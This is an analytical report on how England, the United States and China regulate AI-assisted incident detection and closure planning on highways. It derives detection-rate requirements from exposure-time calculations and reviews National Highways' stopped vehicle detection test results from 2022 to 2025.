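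National Highways' *GG 104 Requirements for safety risk assessment* (2025) sets out that process and is part of the manual that governs work on Britain's trunk roads. It applies to any activity that can directly or indirectly affect safety on those roads, and explicitly includes operating equipment and revising procedures. The requirements below come from its annex for England. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own annexes.

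GG 104 forms part of the works specification, so a contractor whose contract includes it must comply. National Highways can also use it to show that it is meeting its duties under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires employers to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable. National Highways' *GG 104 Requirements for safety risk assessment Frequently asked questions* (2023), written for the previous edition, rules out any departure from the standard and applies it to outside organisations whose activities affect safety on the company's roads. It also describes the framework as particularly useful for new activities with no safety record. GG 104 does not replace the 1974 Act, and following it does not guarantee that a court would find the risk low enough.

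GG 104's definition of a safety-related system fits decision support well. Such a system performs a function needed to manage safety but is not fully responsible for controlling a hazard, and its failure is dangerous only in combination with another failure or human error. A missed alarm for the lorry, for example, leads to harm only if nobody else notices the lorry in time. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, other safeguards can take a system out of the high-risk class, whereas GG 104 keeps the system within its process and requires National Highways to manage it and assure its performance.

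The assessment must cover workers, road users and other people nearby. The assessor sets a baseline from current or recent safety performance, identifies the foreseeable hazards, and compares the expected risk with the baseline. If the remaining risk rises for any hazard or any group of people, the senior person accountable for the project must accept the increase. So if a planner shortens drivers' delays by sending traffic officers into live lanes sooner, the assessor cannot simply combine the effects on drivers and officers into a single average.

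The level of review an assessment receives depends on whether the activity is type A, B or C. Type A is familiar work, and type C is work with little or no precedent. The assessor grades six features separately. The table shows illustrative grades that National Highways might give a trial of the planner in one control centre.

| Feature | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prior experience | B | Other road operators have prototypes |
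| Standards and procedures | C | No standard covers AI-recommended closures |
| Effect on the organisation | B | Operators need new training and instructions |
| Scale | B | One control centre, but a long stretch of network |
| Technical novelty | B | The technology needs adapting to English roads |
| Stakeholders | C | Police, fire crews and drivers may want different things |

Four of the six features are type B, so the trial is type B overall. The two type C features need more rigorous analysis. The project manager must form a safety control review group from the parts of the company that the trial affects. GG 104 also requires referral to a national group if any feature other than stakeholder interest is type C and the scale could rise to type C. A trial intended to lead to use in all seven control centres would meet both conditions.

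An additional camera alarm could receive much less scrutiny. If National Highways treated it as familiar technology under existing procedures, it might be type A, and the manager responsible for the activity could agree the assessment without a review group. That is reasonable for another unit of a proven detector but harder to justify for a new detection model that performs the same function, because the old model's safety record is weak evidence about the new one. The grading of technical novelty is therefore worth challenging.

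GG 104 sets no minimum detection rate and no limit on wrong recommendations. It warns assessors that putting numbers on a largely qualitative judgement can make it look more accurate than it is. The review groups are internal to National Highways, although their members should be competent and come from several parts of the business. An assessment with weak evidence can pass every stage if the reviewers do not know what good evidence about an AI system looks like. However, GG 104 requires a documented review whenever anything that affects the activity changes, which would include a new version of the model. The tunnel directive has no requirement as explicit for small changes.

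### The United States

Federal regulation in the United States does contain accuracy and timing figures, but they apply to information for the public. The eCFR's *Real-Time System Management Information Program* (2010), usually cited as 23 CFR 511, requires every state to run a programme that makes traffic conditions available to travellers and other agencies. The eCFR is the online edition of federal regulations. The programme must cover at least the state's Interstate highways and, in metropolitan areas of more than a million people, other important routes that the state designates. Its main figures are:

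- Information about an incident that blocks a lane or road must be available within 10 minutes of verification in those metropolitan areas, and within 20 minutes elsewhere.
- The programme's designed accuracy must be at least 85%.
- Its designed availability must be at least 90%.

All three were still in the regulation on 6 August 2026. They bind the states, which must also explain how they will check the information's quality and what they will do if it falls below these levels. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), which distributes federal road funding, must agree that the checks are reasonable. It then monitors compliance through its normal oversight of federally funded projects.

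The time limit starts when someone verifies the incident. Suppose the lorry stops at 02:10 on a rural Interstate and nobody verifies the incident until 02:40. The state still complies if it publishes the information at 03:00, when drivers have gone 50 minutes without an official warning. An AI alarm that brought verification forward to 02:11 would make the road much safer, but the regulation does not require it.

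The 85% figure is also easy to misuse because it measures accuracy, not the share of incidents detected. The regulation defines accuracy as the agreement between data and a source assumed to be correct. If the system misses the lorry, there may be no report to check, and the measured accuracy could stay high unless the state's method also looks for missed incidents. Proof that a detector finds 85% of stopped vehicles is therefore not proof of compliance with 23 CFR 511, or vice versa.

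A companion regulation, 23 CFR 940, governs how states develop traffic technology with money from the federal Highway Trust Fund. It requires a systems engineering analysis scaled to the project. The analysis must define the system's requirements and each agency's role, compare alternative designs, identify the relevant standards and test procedures, and list what the state needs to operate the system. The state must demonstrate compliance before FHWA authorises the money for implementation.

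This regulation is the more useful of the two for an AI planner because it covers systems that give advice as well as those that publish information. A state would have to write down the planner's purpose and how it will test the planner. But the regulation does not prescribe the content of the requirements. A complete analysis could include "The system shall recommend appropriate closures", even though no test could show that a system fails this requirement. The regulation does not cover a planner that a state buys entirely with its own money.

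Federal policy on government AI is more demanding but probably does not apply to state control centres. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, issued memo M-25-21. The memo classes AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It presumes that AI used for safety-critical functions of traffic control systems is high-impact. A federal agency must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it and provide suitable human oversight. If the system does not meet these minimum practices, the agency must stop using it unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

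The lorry alarm and the planner could both be high-impact under this definition, since operators would base safety decisions on them. But the memo is addressed to federal agencies, and state transport departments run most American highway control centres. Federal funding alone does not make a state's system federal. FHWA could write similar conditions into a grant, or a state could adopt them voluntarily. The memo contains no accuracy threshold, and each agency largely checks its own compliance.

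State AI laws do not clearly fill this gap. The closest is probably Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025, which requires a risk management policy when AI controls a critical infrastructure facility in whole or in part. This wording fits automatic road closure better than advice, because an operator who can reject a recommendation still controls the road. It is also doubtful that a public highway counts as a facility under the Act, which draws on laws protecting sites such as refineries and power stations.

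### China

Chinese law separates the company that runs an expressway from the authorities that can close it. Under Article 40 of the Road Traffic Safety Law, the traffic police can impose traffic control when a disaster, severe weather or a major crash seriously affects safety and other measures are not enough. Most Chinese expressways charge tolls, and the national toll road regulations also leave speed restrictions and closures in such conditions to the police. The expressway company must cooperate and tell drivers about these measures. It must also warn drivers at entrances or on roadside signs when a crash or damaged road affects traffic.

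An operator in the company's control centre may therefore receive a recommendation to close the road but lack the power to do so. The operator has to pass the recommendation to the police, who may not have seen the camera image and may not know how often the planner is wrong. English operators face a similar difficulty when the police lead, but in China this division of powers applies to closures more generally. A test of the planner should include the message that reaches the police and the time they need to act on it.

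In a larger emergency, the decision can shift again, this time to the local government. The national Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, makes local governments responsible for handling emergencies in their areas and allows them to seal off dangerous places, set up cordons and impose traffic control. If the lorry leaked and threatened a nearby town, the local government could take charge of a response that had started as a breakdown.

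Chinese ministries add more detailed procedures. The Ministry of Public Security's 2008 rules on expressway emergencies set four levels of police response, based on how long traffic has been blocked and how wide an area is affected. The Ministry of Transport's 2011 rules on transport emergencies require plans, drills, monitoring and reporting. The numbers in these rules determine which authorities must respond and do not measure whether a recommendation was right. English translations of Chinese rules often use "emergency disposal" for carrying out the response plan.

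The technical standard GB/T 28789 gives performance figures for video incident detectors. The "T" marks it as recommended, so a supplier has to meet it only if a contract or another rule makes it compulsory.

China's policy on AI in transport mainly promotes adoption. In September 2025 the Ministry of Transport and six other government bodies issued guidance on "AI plus transport", with goals for 2027 and 2030. The guidance encourages transport authorities and companies to use AI and calls for them to manage its risks. It is not a technical safety standard, and it does not specify how good a road operator's planner must be.

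China has no general AI law that would supply the missing requirement. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, so they would not normally cover a language model used only by control-centre staff. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 commit the state to better monitoring of AI risks and stronger safety supervision, but only in general terms. For now, an expressway company has to combine the emergency rules, the detector standard and its own contract.

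### Comparing the rules

| Rule | Who writes it | Binding? | Numbers | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU tunnel directive | EU legislators | Yes, through national law | Tunnel length and traffic; none for detector accuracy | Safety officer, inspection entity, public authority |
| English licence and investment strategy | Transport secretary | Yes, on National Highways | Incident clearance, technology availability | ORR, largely from company data |
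| GG 104 | National Highways | Yes, within the company and through contracts | None for accuracy | Activity manager or internal review groups |
| 23 CFR 511 | FHWA | Yes, on states | 10 or 20 minutes; 85% accuracy; 90% availability | States, with FHWA oversight |
| 23 CFR 940 | FHWA | Yes, if federal highway money pays | None | State and FHWA, before funding |
| M-25-21 | OMB | Yes, on federal agencies only | None for accuracy | The agency itself |
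| Chinese emergency rules | Legislature, State Council and ministries | Yes | Levels of response | Police, transport authorities and governments |
| GB/T 28789 | Chinese standards authorities | Only if a contract or rule requires it | Detector performance | Testing body or buyer |

The numbers in these rules apply to equipment, published information or the response as a whole. None of the rules sets a maximum share of wrong recommendations. They govern advice through process, requiring someone to analyse the risk, document the requirements, obtain an opinion or leave the decision to an authorised person. The closest to a rule about the advice itself is the tunnel directive's instruction to close the appropriate tubes, which includes no number.

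This difference is reasonable because every control centre can test detection in the same way, by stopping a vehicle in front of a camera and timing the alarm. The right closure, by contrast, depends on the load, the traffic, the nearest junction and whether there is a tunnel. A national rule that 95% of recommendations must be correct would mean little without an agreed way to judge them, and a planner could meet it while failing only in the rare incidents that kill people.

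Process rules are still a weak substitute unless someone sets a requirement within them. GG 104 and 23 CFR 940 both allow a precise requirement, such as never recommending a closure that would leave traffic standing in the tunnel, but they also allow a vague one. In all four jurisdictions, the road operator or its supplier will usually have to decide how often a planner may be wrong and in which situations it may never be wrong, then justify those limits based on the harm an error could cause.

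## Deriving a requirement from the hazard

England already has a numerical requirement for stopped vehicle alarms. *Detection on the Motorway and Trunk Road Network* (2018), which like GG 104 is part of the Design Manual for Roads and Bridges, requires a system to raise an alarm for at least 80% of stopped vehicles, to do so within 20 seconds, and to keep false alarms below 15% of all alarms. It attributes these figures to "initial trials of SVD" (stopped vehicle detection), so they probably reflect what the radar could do at the time rather than how much protection a driver in a stopped car needs.

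Netten, Baan and colleagues (2013), in *Summary Report with Final Results and Recommendations*, give a European example of requirements for a motorway without a hard shoulder. The system should detect over 90% of accidents and breakdowns, with a minimum of 80%, and should do so in under 10 seconds, with a maximum of one minute. They call the grades behind these figures "guestimates" and advise road authorities to substitute their own. They also accept a medium false alarm rate, defined as under 2.5 per kilometre per day, which would allow up to 125 false alarms a day on a 50 km motorway.

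To derive a requirement from harm, the road operator has to identify what could go wrong, estimate the harm, and decide how much is acceptable before calculating how well the system must perform.

### The hazards of advice

National Highways gives assessors a simple check in GG 104. A well-identified hazard fits a sentence of the form "because of this hazard, this risk might occur, which would lead to these events". For the lorry with the flammable load, the sentence could be "because the system has not detected an unlit lorry in lane 1, drivers might approach it at full speed, which would lead to a collision and a fire". "The AI is inaccurate" does not fit because it does not describe an event on the road.

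The table applies the same approach to the main ways advice can be wrong. Most hazards have several causes, and those listed are examples.

| Hazard | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Missed incident | The camera image of a dark lorry has too little contrast | Traffic approaches at full speed until someone phones |
| Late alarm | The software waits to be sure that the vehicle has stopped | Drivers reach the lorry before the signs change |
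| Wrong location | Someone has moved the camera since its calibration | The operator searches the wrong stretch, and the warning may appear beyond the lorry |
| Wrong lane or carriageway closed | The system's map has the two directions reversed | Lane 1 stays open, and crews may arrive on the wrong side |
| Traffic sent towards a fire | The planner has no data on smoke or on queues in the tunnel | Vehicles stand in smoke with no way out |
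| No advice when the operator expects it | A data link fails without a fault warning | The operator takes silence to mean that the road is clear |
| False alarm | A shadow or a piece of debris resembles a vehicle | Drivers slow down for nothing, and operators take the next alarm less seriously |

A detection rate addresses only the first of these hazards. The others need their own requirements, which should also be derived from the harm. For location, the Design Manual for Roads and Bridges allows an error of 25 metres either way and requires the correct carriageway. That is accurate enough to find a lorry with a camera on an open road, but it may not be enough beside a tunnel entrance, where a 25-metre error could leave it unclear whether the lorry is inside. The manual does not require the system to identify the lane, so an alarm could comply and still be too imprecise for a planner that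 recommends which lane to close. Netten and colleagues ask for lane-level accuracy.

Hazards can also combine. A failed data link is more dangerous once operators trust the alarm and look at the cameras less.

### Calculating the time without protection

A stopped vehicle is unprotected from the moment it stops until a red X closes its lane. Assume that expected harm is proportional to this time, so that two minutes are twice as dangerous as one. Then:

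Expected unprotected time = (share detected × time with an alarm) + (share missed × time without an alarm)

The following values are illustrative, although they are based on published figures:

- **Detection:** the system detects 80% of stopped vehicles and raises the alarm after 20 seconds.
- **Closing the lane:** this takes 180 seconds once the operator knows about the vehicle. In a debate recorded in the House of Commons' *All-lane Running Motorways* (2020), a speaker said that Highways England allowed up to three minutes.
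- **Finding a vehicle without an alarm:** this takes 1,020 seconds, or 17 minutes. The AA (2019), a British motoring organisation, quotes an average of 17 minutes and 1 second from a 2016 Highways England report on breakdowns on the M25.

A vehicle is therefore unprotected for 20 + 180 = 200 seconds with an alarm and 1,020 + 180 = 1,200 seconds without one. The expected time is:

(0.8 × 200) + (0.2 × 1,200) = 160 + 240 = 400 seconds

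Without the system, a vehicle would be unprotected for 1,200 seconds on average. The system cuts this to 400 seconds, which reduces the expected harm to a third. It raises no alarm for one vehicle in five, and these misses account for 240 of the 400 seconds.

Halving each parameter in turn shows which matters most.

| Change | Expected unprotected time | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 seconds | |
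| Alarm after 10 seconds instead of 20 | 392 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Lane closed in 90 seconds instead of 180 | 310 seconds | 90 seconds |
| 10% of vehicles missed instead of 20% | 300 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Missed vehicles found in 510 seconds instead of 1,020 | 298 seconds | 102 seconds |

The time to detect hardly matters at this scale. Each percentage point added to the detection rate saves 10 seconds, while each second taken off the time to detect saves 0.8 seconds. A designer could therefore let the software wait up to 12 seconds longer before raising an alarm if this increased the detection rate by one percentage point. On these figures, a road operator should pay for fewer misses rather than for the speed that suppliers often advertise.

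The road operator can also reduce harm without changing the AI. Finding missed vehicles twice as fast reduces harm as much as halving the number of misses. *Improving responses to stopped vehicle incidents* (Sharpe, Cornwell and colleagues, 2022) describes virtual reality trials in which most participants did not know which number to call about a stopped vehicle and would have called the police by default. The researchers also noted delays between emergency calls and contact with the control centre. A faster link from the police to the control centre could be a cheaper safety measure than a new detection model.

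The calculation also helps resolve an ambiguity in the English requirement. Contracts Finder's *Stopped Vehicle Detection (SVD) Pre-Procurement Questionnaire* specifies an alarm within 20 seconds of each vehicle stopping, whereas *Performance of stopped vehicle detection systems on smart motorways* (Larkinson, 2023) describes the target as an average. Some systems would pass under one reading and fail under the other. Highways Magazine reports that fewer than half of the schemes in one retest detected enough vehicles within 20 seconds. If harm is proportional to time, the driver loses 20 seconds of protection when the alarm comes after 40 seconds, and 1,000 seconds when it never comes. Counting the late alarm as a miss would therefore greatly exaggerate the harm. An average is the better measure for this purpose, as long as a separate detection rate accounts for the vehicles that never trigger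 an alarm.

### From acceptable harm to a detection rate

The road operator can use the same formula to derive a requirement from the harm it will accept. Suppose it removes a hard shoulder, which makes stops in a live lane three times as common, and it wants these stops to cause no more harm in total than before. Exposure per stop must then fall to a third, from 1,200 seconds to 400. With the other values unchanged, the system must detect at least 80% of stopped vehicles. If stops became four times as common, the exposure limit would be 300 seconds and the required detection rate 90%.

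The first result matches the English figure only by coincidence, since that figure came from trials. It may also be too low. According to The AA, Highways England's own analysis found that the danger more than tripled compared with a motorway with a hard shoulder. The derivation lets anyone who disagrees with the result point to the assumption they dispute.

The weakest assumption is that every minute is equally dangerous for every vehicle. Both the detector and approaching drivers are more likely to miss a dark lorry at night. If the missed fifth of vehicles are twice as dangerous per minute as the rest, the system reduces harm to 44% of its original level instead of 33%. The road operator should therefore set separate detection rates for the most dangerous conditions. The Design Manual for Roads and Bridges partly does this by requiring detection in all weather and lighting, and by advising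 against blind spots on steep inclines and at breakdown hotspots.

An average also doesn't show how long the slowest searches take. Highways Magazine's *Drivers are 'sitting ducks'* reports that operators in the same M25 study took over 15 minutes to find 36% of the breakdowns and more than an hour to find one. A shorter time is not necessarily safe either. The speaker in the House of Commons debate described the death of Jason Mercer, whose stationary vehicle went undetected for more than six minutes. The lane closed only after the fatal crash.

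### Including the operator

The calculation so far assumes that the operator acts on every alarm. An operator who is busy with another incident, or who dismisses the alarm as false, may leave the lane open. The vehicle is then at much the same risk as one the system missed, unless a warning sign comes on automatically.

Suppose operators act in time on 90% of correct alarms. The share of vehicles that benefit falls from 80% to 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, and the expected unprotected time becomes:

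(0.72 × 200) + (0.28 × 1,200) = 144 + 336 = 480 seconds

To get back to 400 seconds, the system would have to detect 89% of vehicles. If operators acted in time on fewer than 80% of correct alarms, even a perfect detector would not be enough.

This gives a basis for limiting false alarms. Suppose a supplier makes the system more sensitive and raises the detection rate to 95%, but because of the additional false alarms, operators act in time on only 70% of correct ones. Then 66.5% of vehicles benefit and the expected time rises to 535 seconds, so the more sensitive system is worse for drivers. TransportXtra's *Safety targets being missed on smart motorways, ORR finds* quotes ORR's warning about the same effect, that false alerts add to operators' workload, reduce confidence and could lead to real alerts being missed. The limit on false alarms should be the point at which greater sensitivity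 stops increasing the share of vehicles that both trigger an alarm and get a timely response. A figure such as 15% is justified only if someone has measured how operators respond at that level.

James, Sharpe and Cornwell (2021), in *Response Current Practices*, expect the human interface to become the most inconsistent part of the system as detection technology improves. If so, a control centre cannot treat the 90% as a constant, because it will depend on the shift, the workload and the operator's recent experience of false alarms.

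### How much risk is acceptable

GG 104 provides two tests of whether the remaining risk is acceptable. One is how it compares with the risk on the existing road, and the other is whether reducing it further is reasonably practicable.

In one National Highways example, the baseline is the existing road and the objective is for road users to be safer than before. The usual measure combines deaths and injuries, counting each injury as a fraction of a death. The test is easy to explain and prevents a new system from making a road more dangerous overall, but it is easy to pass when the existing road is unsafe. In the calculation above, a system that detected only 10% of stopped vehicles would pass because it would reduce the average exposure from 1,200 to 1,100 seconds.

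A comparison of averages can also hide harm to particular people. If operators stopped watching the cameras after installation, a system with an 80% detection rate would still improve the average unless missed vehicles stayed unprotected for more than 87 minutes. A driver the system missed could wait an hour and be much worse off than before. Comparisons between types of road have the same problem. National Highways reports that collisions with stopped vehicles make up 5.26% of collisions on motorways that have lost their hard shoulder and 2.99% on conventional ones, while collisions between moving vehicles are less likely on the former. The total could improve while the risk to people in stopped vehicles rises, which is why assessors under GG 104 must also look at each group separately.

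The comparison is also hard to verify afterwards. National Highways warns that one collision with a death or serious injury can change a project's results significantly, and that predicted improvements may look very different from the actual data. A road operator would therefore learn more in the first year from measured exposure times than from casualty figures.

Reasonable practicability is more demanding because the road operator must reduce risk further, even if the road is already safer than before, unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. GG 104 supports this judgement with a benefit-cost ratio, the value of the harm prevented divided by the cost. A ratio above 2 is a good return. If the ratio is between 1 and 2, an assessor may weigh the measure against other options. A measure with a ratio below 1 can still be justified if the event is unlikely but severe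 and many people would be exposed.

Suppose the remaining harm from stopped vehicles costs £2 million a year, and a better model would raise the detection rate from 80% to 90%. Expected exposure falls by a quarter, from 400 to 300 seconds, so the benefit is £500,000 a year. If the model costs £400,000 a year, the ratio of benefit to cost is 1.25, and the operator could reasonably decide either way. At £1 million a year the ratio is 0.5, which would usually rule the model out. Near the tunnel, where a collision with the lorry could trap many people in smoke, the road operator might still have to buy it.

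This flexibility is also the test's weakness. Two competent assessors can reach different answers, so a supplier can't know in advance what performance they will accept. The benefit depends on estimates of rare harm, and the organisation that judges the cost is usually the one that would pay it. The answer also changes over time. A detection rate that was the best available in 2018 may be too low once a better model costs little more. A road operator should therefore use the tests to set a number, record the reasoning, and recalculate when technology or traffic changes.

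GG 104 also allows one group's risk to rise if the benefit to other groups outweighs the increase. All the groups must face the same hazard, and the risk to each must remain tolerable.

### The safety integrity levels of IEC 61508

Other industries use the international standard IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, to express how dependable a safety system must be. The standard covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. An overview by IEC (2022) lists "information-based decision support tools where erroneous results affect safety" among the systems the standard can apply to, although control centres are not an obvious application.

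The standard has four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Each applies to a specific safety function, such as detecting a stopped vehicle, rather than to a whole product. The level depends on how much the function must reduce risk after allowing for other protection. In IEC's example, a fatal event would happen about once in 10 years without protection, and a function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 lowers that to about once in 800 years.

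| Level | Minimum risk reduction | Failures on demand, fewer than | Dangerous failures, fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10 times | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| SIL 2 | 100 times | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1,000 times | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 10,000 times | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million hours |

A demand is an occasion when the function has to work, in this case a vehicle stopping in a live lane. A detector that misses 15% of stopped vehicles therefore fails on 15% of demands, which exceeds the 10% ceiling for SIL 1, the lowest level. The English requirement allows detectors to miss 20%, twice that ceiling.

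However, failure on demand is the wrong measure for a busy road. According to HSE, the British safety regulator, failure on demand applies to systems that have to act no more than once a year, while systems that act more often use the failure rate per hour. The road in the first section's example has 50 cameras and 100 stops in a 30-day month. A detector that misses 15% of them fails 15 times in 720 hours, or once every 48 hours, which is about 2,000 times the SIL 1 limit. Assessing each camera separately gives one failure in 2,400 hours, still about 40 times the limit.

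The hourly result is only a rough guide, because engineers normally use this measure for equipment that stays broken until someone repairs it, whereas a detector that misses one lorry may detect the next. Many missed vehicles also come to no harm because approaching drivers see them. But the detector fails on either measure, so nobody should credit it with even a tenfold reduction in risk. It may still be worth having, since it reduced exposure to a third in the calculation, but the road operator also needs other protection, such as camera patrols, emergency telephones and places to stop off the carriageway.

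### Broken equipment and wrong answers

The Design Manual for Roads and Bridges requires detection equipment to run for at least five years on average between failures. On a road with 100 stops a month, 6,000 vehicles would stop in that time. A radar could run the whole five years without a fault, miss 1,200 of those vehicles and still meet the 80% detection requirement. Its reliability figure would not include the misses.

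IEC separates random hardware failures, which come from wear, from systematic failures, which come from causes such as a wrong specification, a software error or poor maintenance. A learned model that fails to recognise a dark lorry is closer to a systematic failure, even if the code has no errors. A second camera protects against hardware failure in the first, but if both run the same model and have a similar view, they will probably both miss the lorry. A different type of sensor, such as radar, is more likely to help.

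Broken equipment can usually report its own fault, so the operator knows to watch that stretch of road, but a working model gives no such warning when it is wrong. The supplier should therefore state how often the system is unavailable separately from how often it is wrong while available.

Systematic failures often begin with the requirement. IEC cites an HSE study of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery. The specification was the primary cause in 44% of them, more than any other stage. The sample is small and none of the incidents involved a road, but the lesson applies to a planner. If nobody writes down that the planner must not leave traffic standing in the tunnel, testing is unlikely to check for it.

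Suppliers will still have no accepted way to convert a learned model's test accuracy into a SIL after the new edition of the standard is published. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* expects the edition in early 2027. Voting on its first part closed on 13 November 2026. IEC (2026) lists AI and human factors among the clarifications to the scope, but limits the related requirements to hazard and risk analysis and otherwise refers readers to outside guidance.

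### The objection that a person decides

Some engineers would object that decision support needs none of this. They would argue that the AI does not close lanes itself, so a wrong recommendation is harmless until an operator accepts it, and operators are trained to reject bad ones. The integrity requirement should therefore apply to the signs and signals. IEC 61508 partly supports this argument, because the required integrity level takes into account other risk reduction, which can include an operator's check.

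However, the check reduces risk only if the operator can detect the error in time. Suppose a planner is wrong in 5% of its recommendations. If operators catch 80% of these errors before acting, they carry out a wrong plan in 1% of cases. If they catch only 20%, the figure is 4%, little better than the 5% without a check. To claim the same tenfold reduction as SIL 1, a road operator would have to show that its operators catch at least 90% of the errors.

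Whether operators can catch the system's error depends on the hazard. They can easily identify a false alarm by checking the camera, but a lorry the system has missed is much harder to catch because nothing prompts them to look. If the system names the opposite carriageway, the operator can detect the error by comparing the recommendation with the camera image, unless the image carries the same wrong label.

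The closure beside the tunnel is the hardest case, because nothing in the camera image would lead the operator to reject it. By the time the operator can see the mistake from the queue, vehicles may already be stopped inside the tunnel. The operator's check should therefore count for little against this hazard, and the system has to provide the protection.

A simple, separate check between the planner and the operator could meet the requirement. Conventional software could compare each recommended closure with a map of the tunnels and block any that would stop traffic within a set distance beyond a tunnel exit. Engineers can specify this check completely and test it against every tunnel on the network, so they could assess it under IEC 61508 in the usual way. It would still depend on the map and the lorry's reported location being correct.

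## Accuracy thresholds for incident detection and how they are tested

The best public record of testing whether a detection system meets its targets on live roads comes from England. National Highways tests its stopped vehicle detection (SVD) radar against the targets in the previous section (80% detection, under 15% false discoveries and an average detection time of 20 seconds), and ORR publishes the results.

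Radar works differently from AI that recognises vehicles on camera, but both raise much the same testing problems.

The Office of Rail and Road's *First Annual Assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network*, published in December 2022, traces the targets to work that began in 2010. The Highways Agency, a forerunner of National Highways, found that vehicles stopped in live lanes would be a greater risk at quiet times on motorways without a hard shoulder. It tested detection technology on the M62 and M25. National Highways has confirmed that the targets partly reflect what the technology could do at the time. There was also a trade-off, because a higher detection rate would have meant slower detection.

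National Highways later estimated that a system performing at these levels would cut the risk from a vehicle stopped in a live lane by 51.8%. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR) asked whether a stricter target would reduce the risk further. Its *Second annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2023) partly answers this, reporting an estimated reduction of 53.1% at a detection rate of 85%. Raising the detection rate by five percentage points thus adds only 1.3 points of risk reduction, whereas the exposure calculation in the previous section gives about four. ORR recommended that National Highways review its estimate using operational data.

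### How the 24-hour test works

National Highways tests each scheme, meaning a stretch of motorway upgraded as one project, when the radar enters service and then once a year. The test has six steps:

1. The company takes 24 hours of recorded CCTV footage from the scheme and the radar alerts from the same period.
2. Reviewers watch the footage and note every time a vehicle comes to a complete stop in a running lane or an emergency area. Vehicles that stop together count as one event. Vehicles queueing in traffic do not count.
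3. They check whether each event has a matching alert, which gives the detection rate.
4. They measure the time to detect for each detected event, then take the average.
5. They check every alert against the footage, which gives the false discovery rate.
6. They leave out events and alerts that the footage cannot settle, which National Highways calls unverified.

The test does not cover the response to an alert. In a separate check of 1,719 alarms in 2023, ORR found that 97.1% had changed a roadside message sign as intended.

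Checking detections against camera footage suits radar, because the cameras provide an independent record, but it suits camera-based AI less well. If a lorry is too dark to see in the image, both the software and the reviewer will miss it, and the test will record no error. A road operator testing camera-based AI therefore needs a second source, such as radar or traffic officers' logs.

The same problem could arise if AI replaces the reviewers. National Highways is investigating video analytics to extend the test beyond 24 hours. More footage would help, but people should still check a sample of the footage in which the software found nothing.

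### The failures of 2022

The first published results covered 17 schemes in five regions. No region met the target for detection or for false discoveries.

| Measure | Target | Regional results | National result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | At least 80% | 59.6% to 79.6% | 67.5% |
| False discovery rate | Below 15% | 63.8% to 83.5% | 74.8% |
| Average time to detect | At most 20 seconds | 15.7 to 64.8 seconds | 47.6 seconds |

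Three in four alerts were false by this measure. Only the North West met the target for detection time. National Highways had finished installing the radar six months ahead of schedule, which ORR says left it little opportunity to apply lessons from the early schemes to the later ones.

The 2022 method was harsh in two respects. Reviewers counted an alert as false if a vehicle had stopped but needed no help, for example because it soon drove off or was standing in a queue. The detection result also depended on how reviewers treated unverified events, and ORR reported the low end of the possible range. Even so, operators had a real problem with short bursts, which National Highways called "mirroring" and said could produce hundreds of alerts and overwhelm operators.

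### The software fix and the new test method

In 2023 National Highways changed the radar software to improve detection and to filter out repeated alerts from queueing traffic. It tried the changes on three schemes and had installed them on the rest by 14 June. Larkinson welcomed the early results in July but warned that they came from only three sites.

The results from 21 schemes later that year met all three targets, with a detection rate of 89%, a false discovery rate of 6% and an average time to detect of 12.2 seconds. But the company had also changed the test to exclude all unverified alerts and any alerts from outside the area the radar is meant to cover. The fall in the false discovery rate from 75% to 6% could therefore have come from better software, a more lenient test or both.

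ORR asked for evidence to separate the effect of the software change from that of the new analysis method. National Highways analysed data from the three pilot schemes, from before and after the software change, using both the old and new methods. All three measures improved under either method. This is good evidence that the software helped, but it does not show how much of the national improvement was real, because the company did not repeat the analysis elsewhere. ORR staff also saw far fewer false alerts when they visited a control centre in 2023 than they had the year before.

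National Highways excluded 3,286 of the 3,850 alerts in the 2023 test, or 85%, as unverified, usually because the camera had been pointing elsewhere. If the camera then turned and showed a stopped vehicle, the alert was almost certainly correct, but nobody could tell when the vehicle had stopped. If it showed an empty lane, the alert could have been false, or the vehicle could have left, as more than half of the verified stops on the M20 lasted less than 135 seconds. The company excluded both kinds of alert because counting only those where the camera found a vehicle would have overstated the radar's accuracy.

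The Office of Rail and Road (ORR)'s *Annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2025) describes a later check on the excluded data. In the 2024 test, 1,352 of 2,180 alerts were unverified. National Highways could judge 73 unverified events and found that the radar had detected 69 of them, or 95%, compared with 86% of verified events. ORR concludes that the published detection rate is representative of all stops.

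That conclusion may be too favourable. Operators turn cameras towards the source of an alarm, so footage from a camera that has just turned is more likely to show vehicles the radar detected. If the radar misses a vehicle while the camera is pointing elsewhere, there may be no alert and no footage of it.

The check also provides little evidence about false alerts. National Highways linked 378 of the unverified alerts to a stopped vehicle, which leaves 974. If all of those were false, the false discovery rate for 2024 would be 47% instead of 6%. The true rate is likely to be well below 47% because so many stops are brief, but the published 6% covers only the alerts that National Highways could confirm or reject from the footage.

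An independent review commissioned by National Highways found the method "capable and statistically meaningful" for monitoring the three measures. It also suggested looking at how often the company tests, and running longer tests on schemes where few vehicles stop.

### What the national averages hide

The Office of Rail and Road's *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2026) contains the first results from all 25 schemes. The table compares them with results from the two previous years, which used the same basic method. The last row is calculated from the published figures.

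| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemes tested | 21 | 12 | 25 |
| Stopped vehicle events | 564 | 476 | 926 |
| Detection rate | 89% | 86% | 85% |
| False discovery rate | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| Average time to detect | 12.2 seconds | 12.9 seconds | 16.2 seconds |
| Detected vehicles that were detected within 20 seconds | 92% | 91% | 88% |
| All stopped vehicles detected within 20 seconds | 82% | 78% | 75% |

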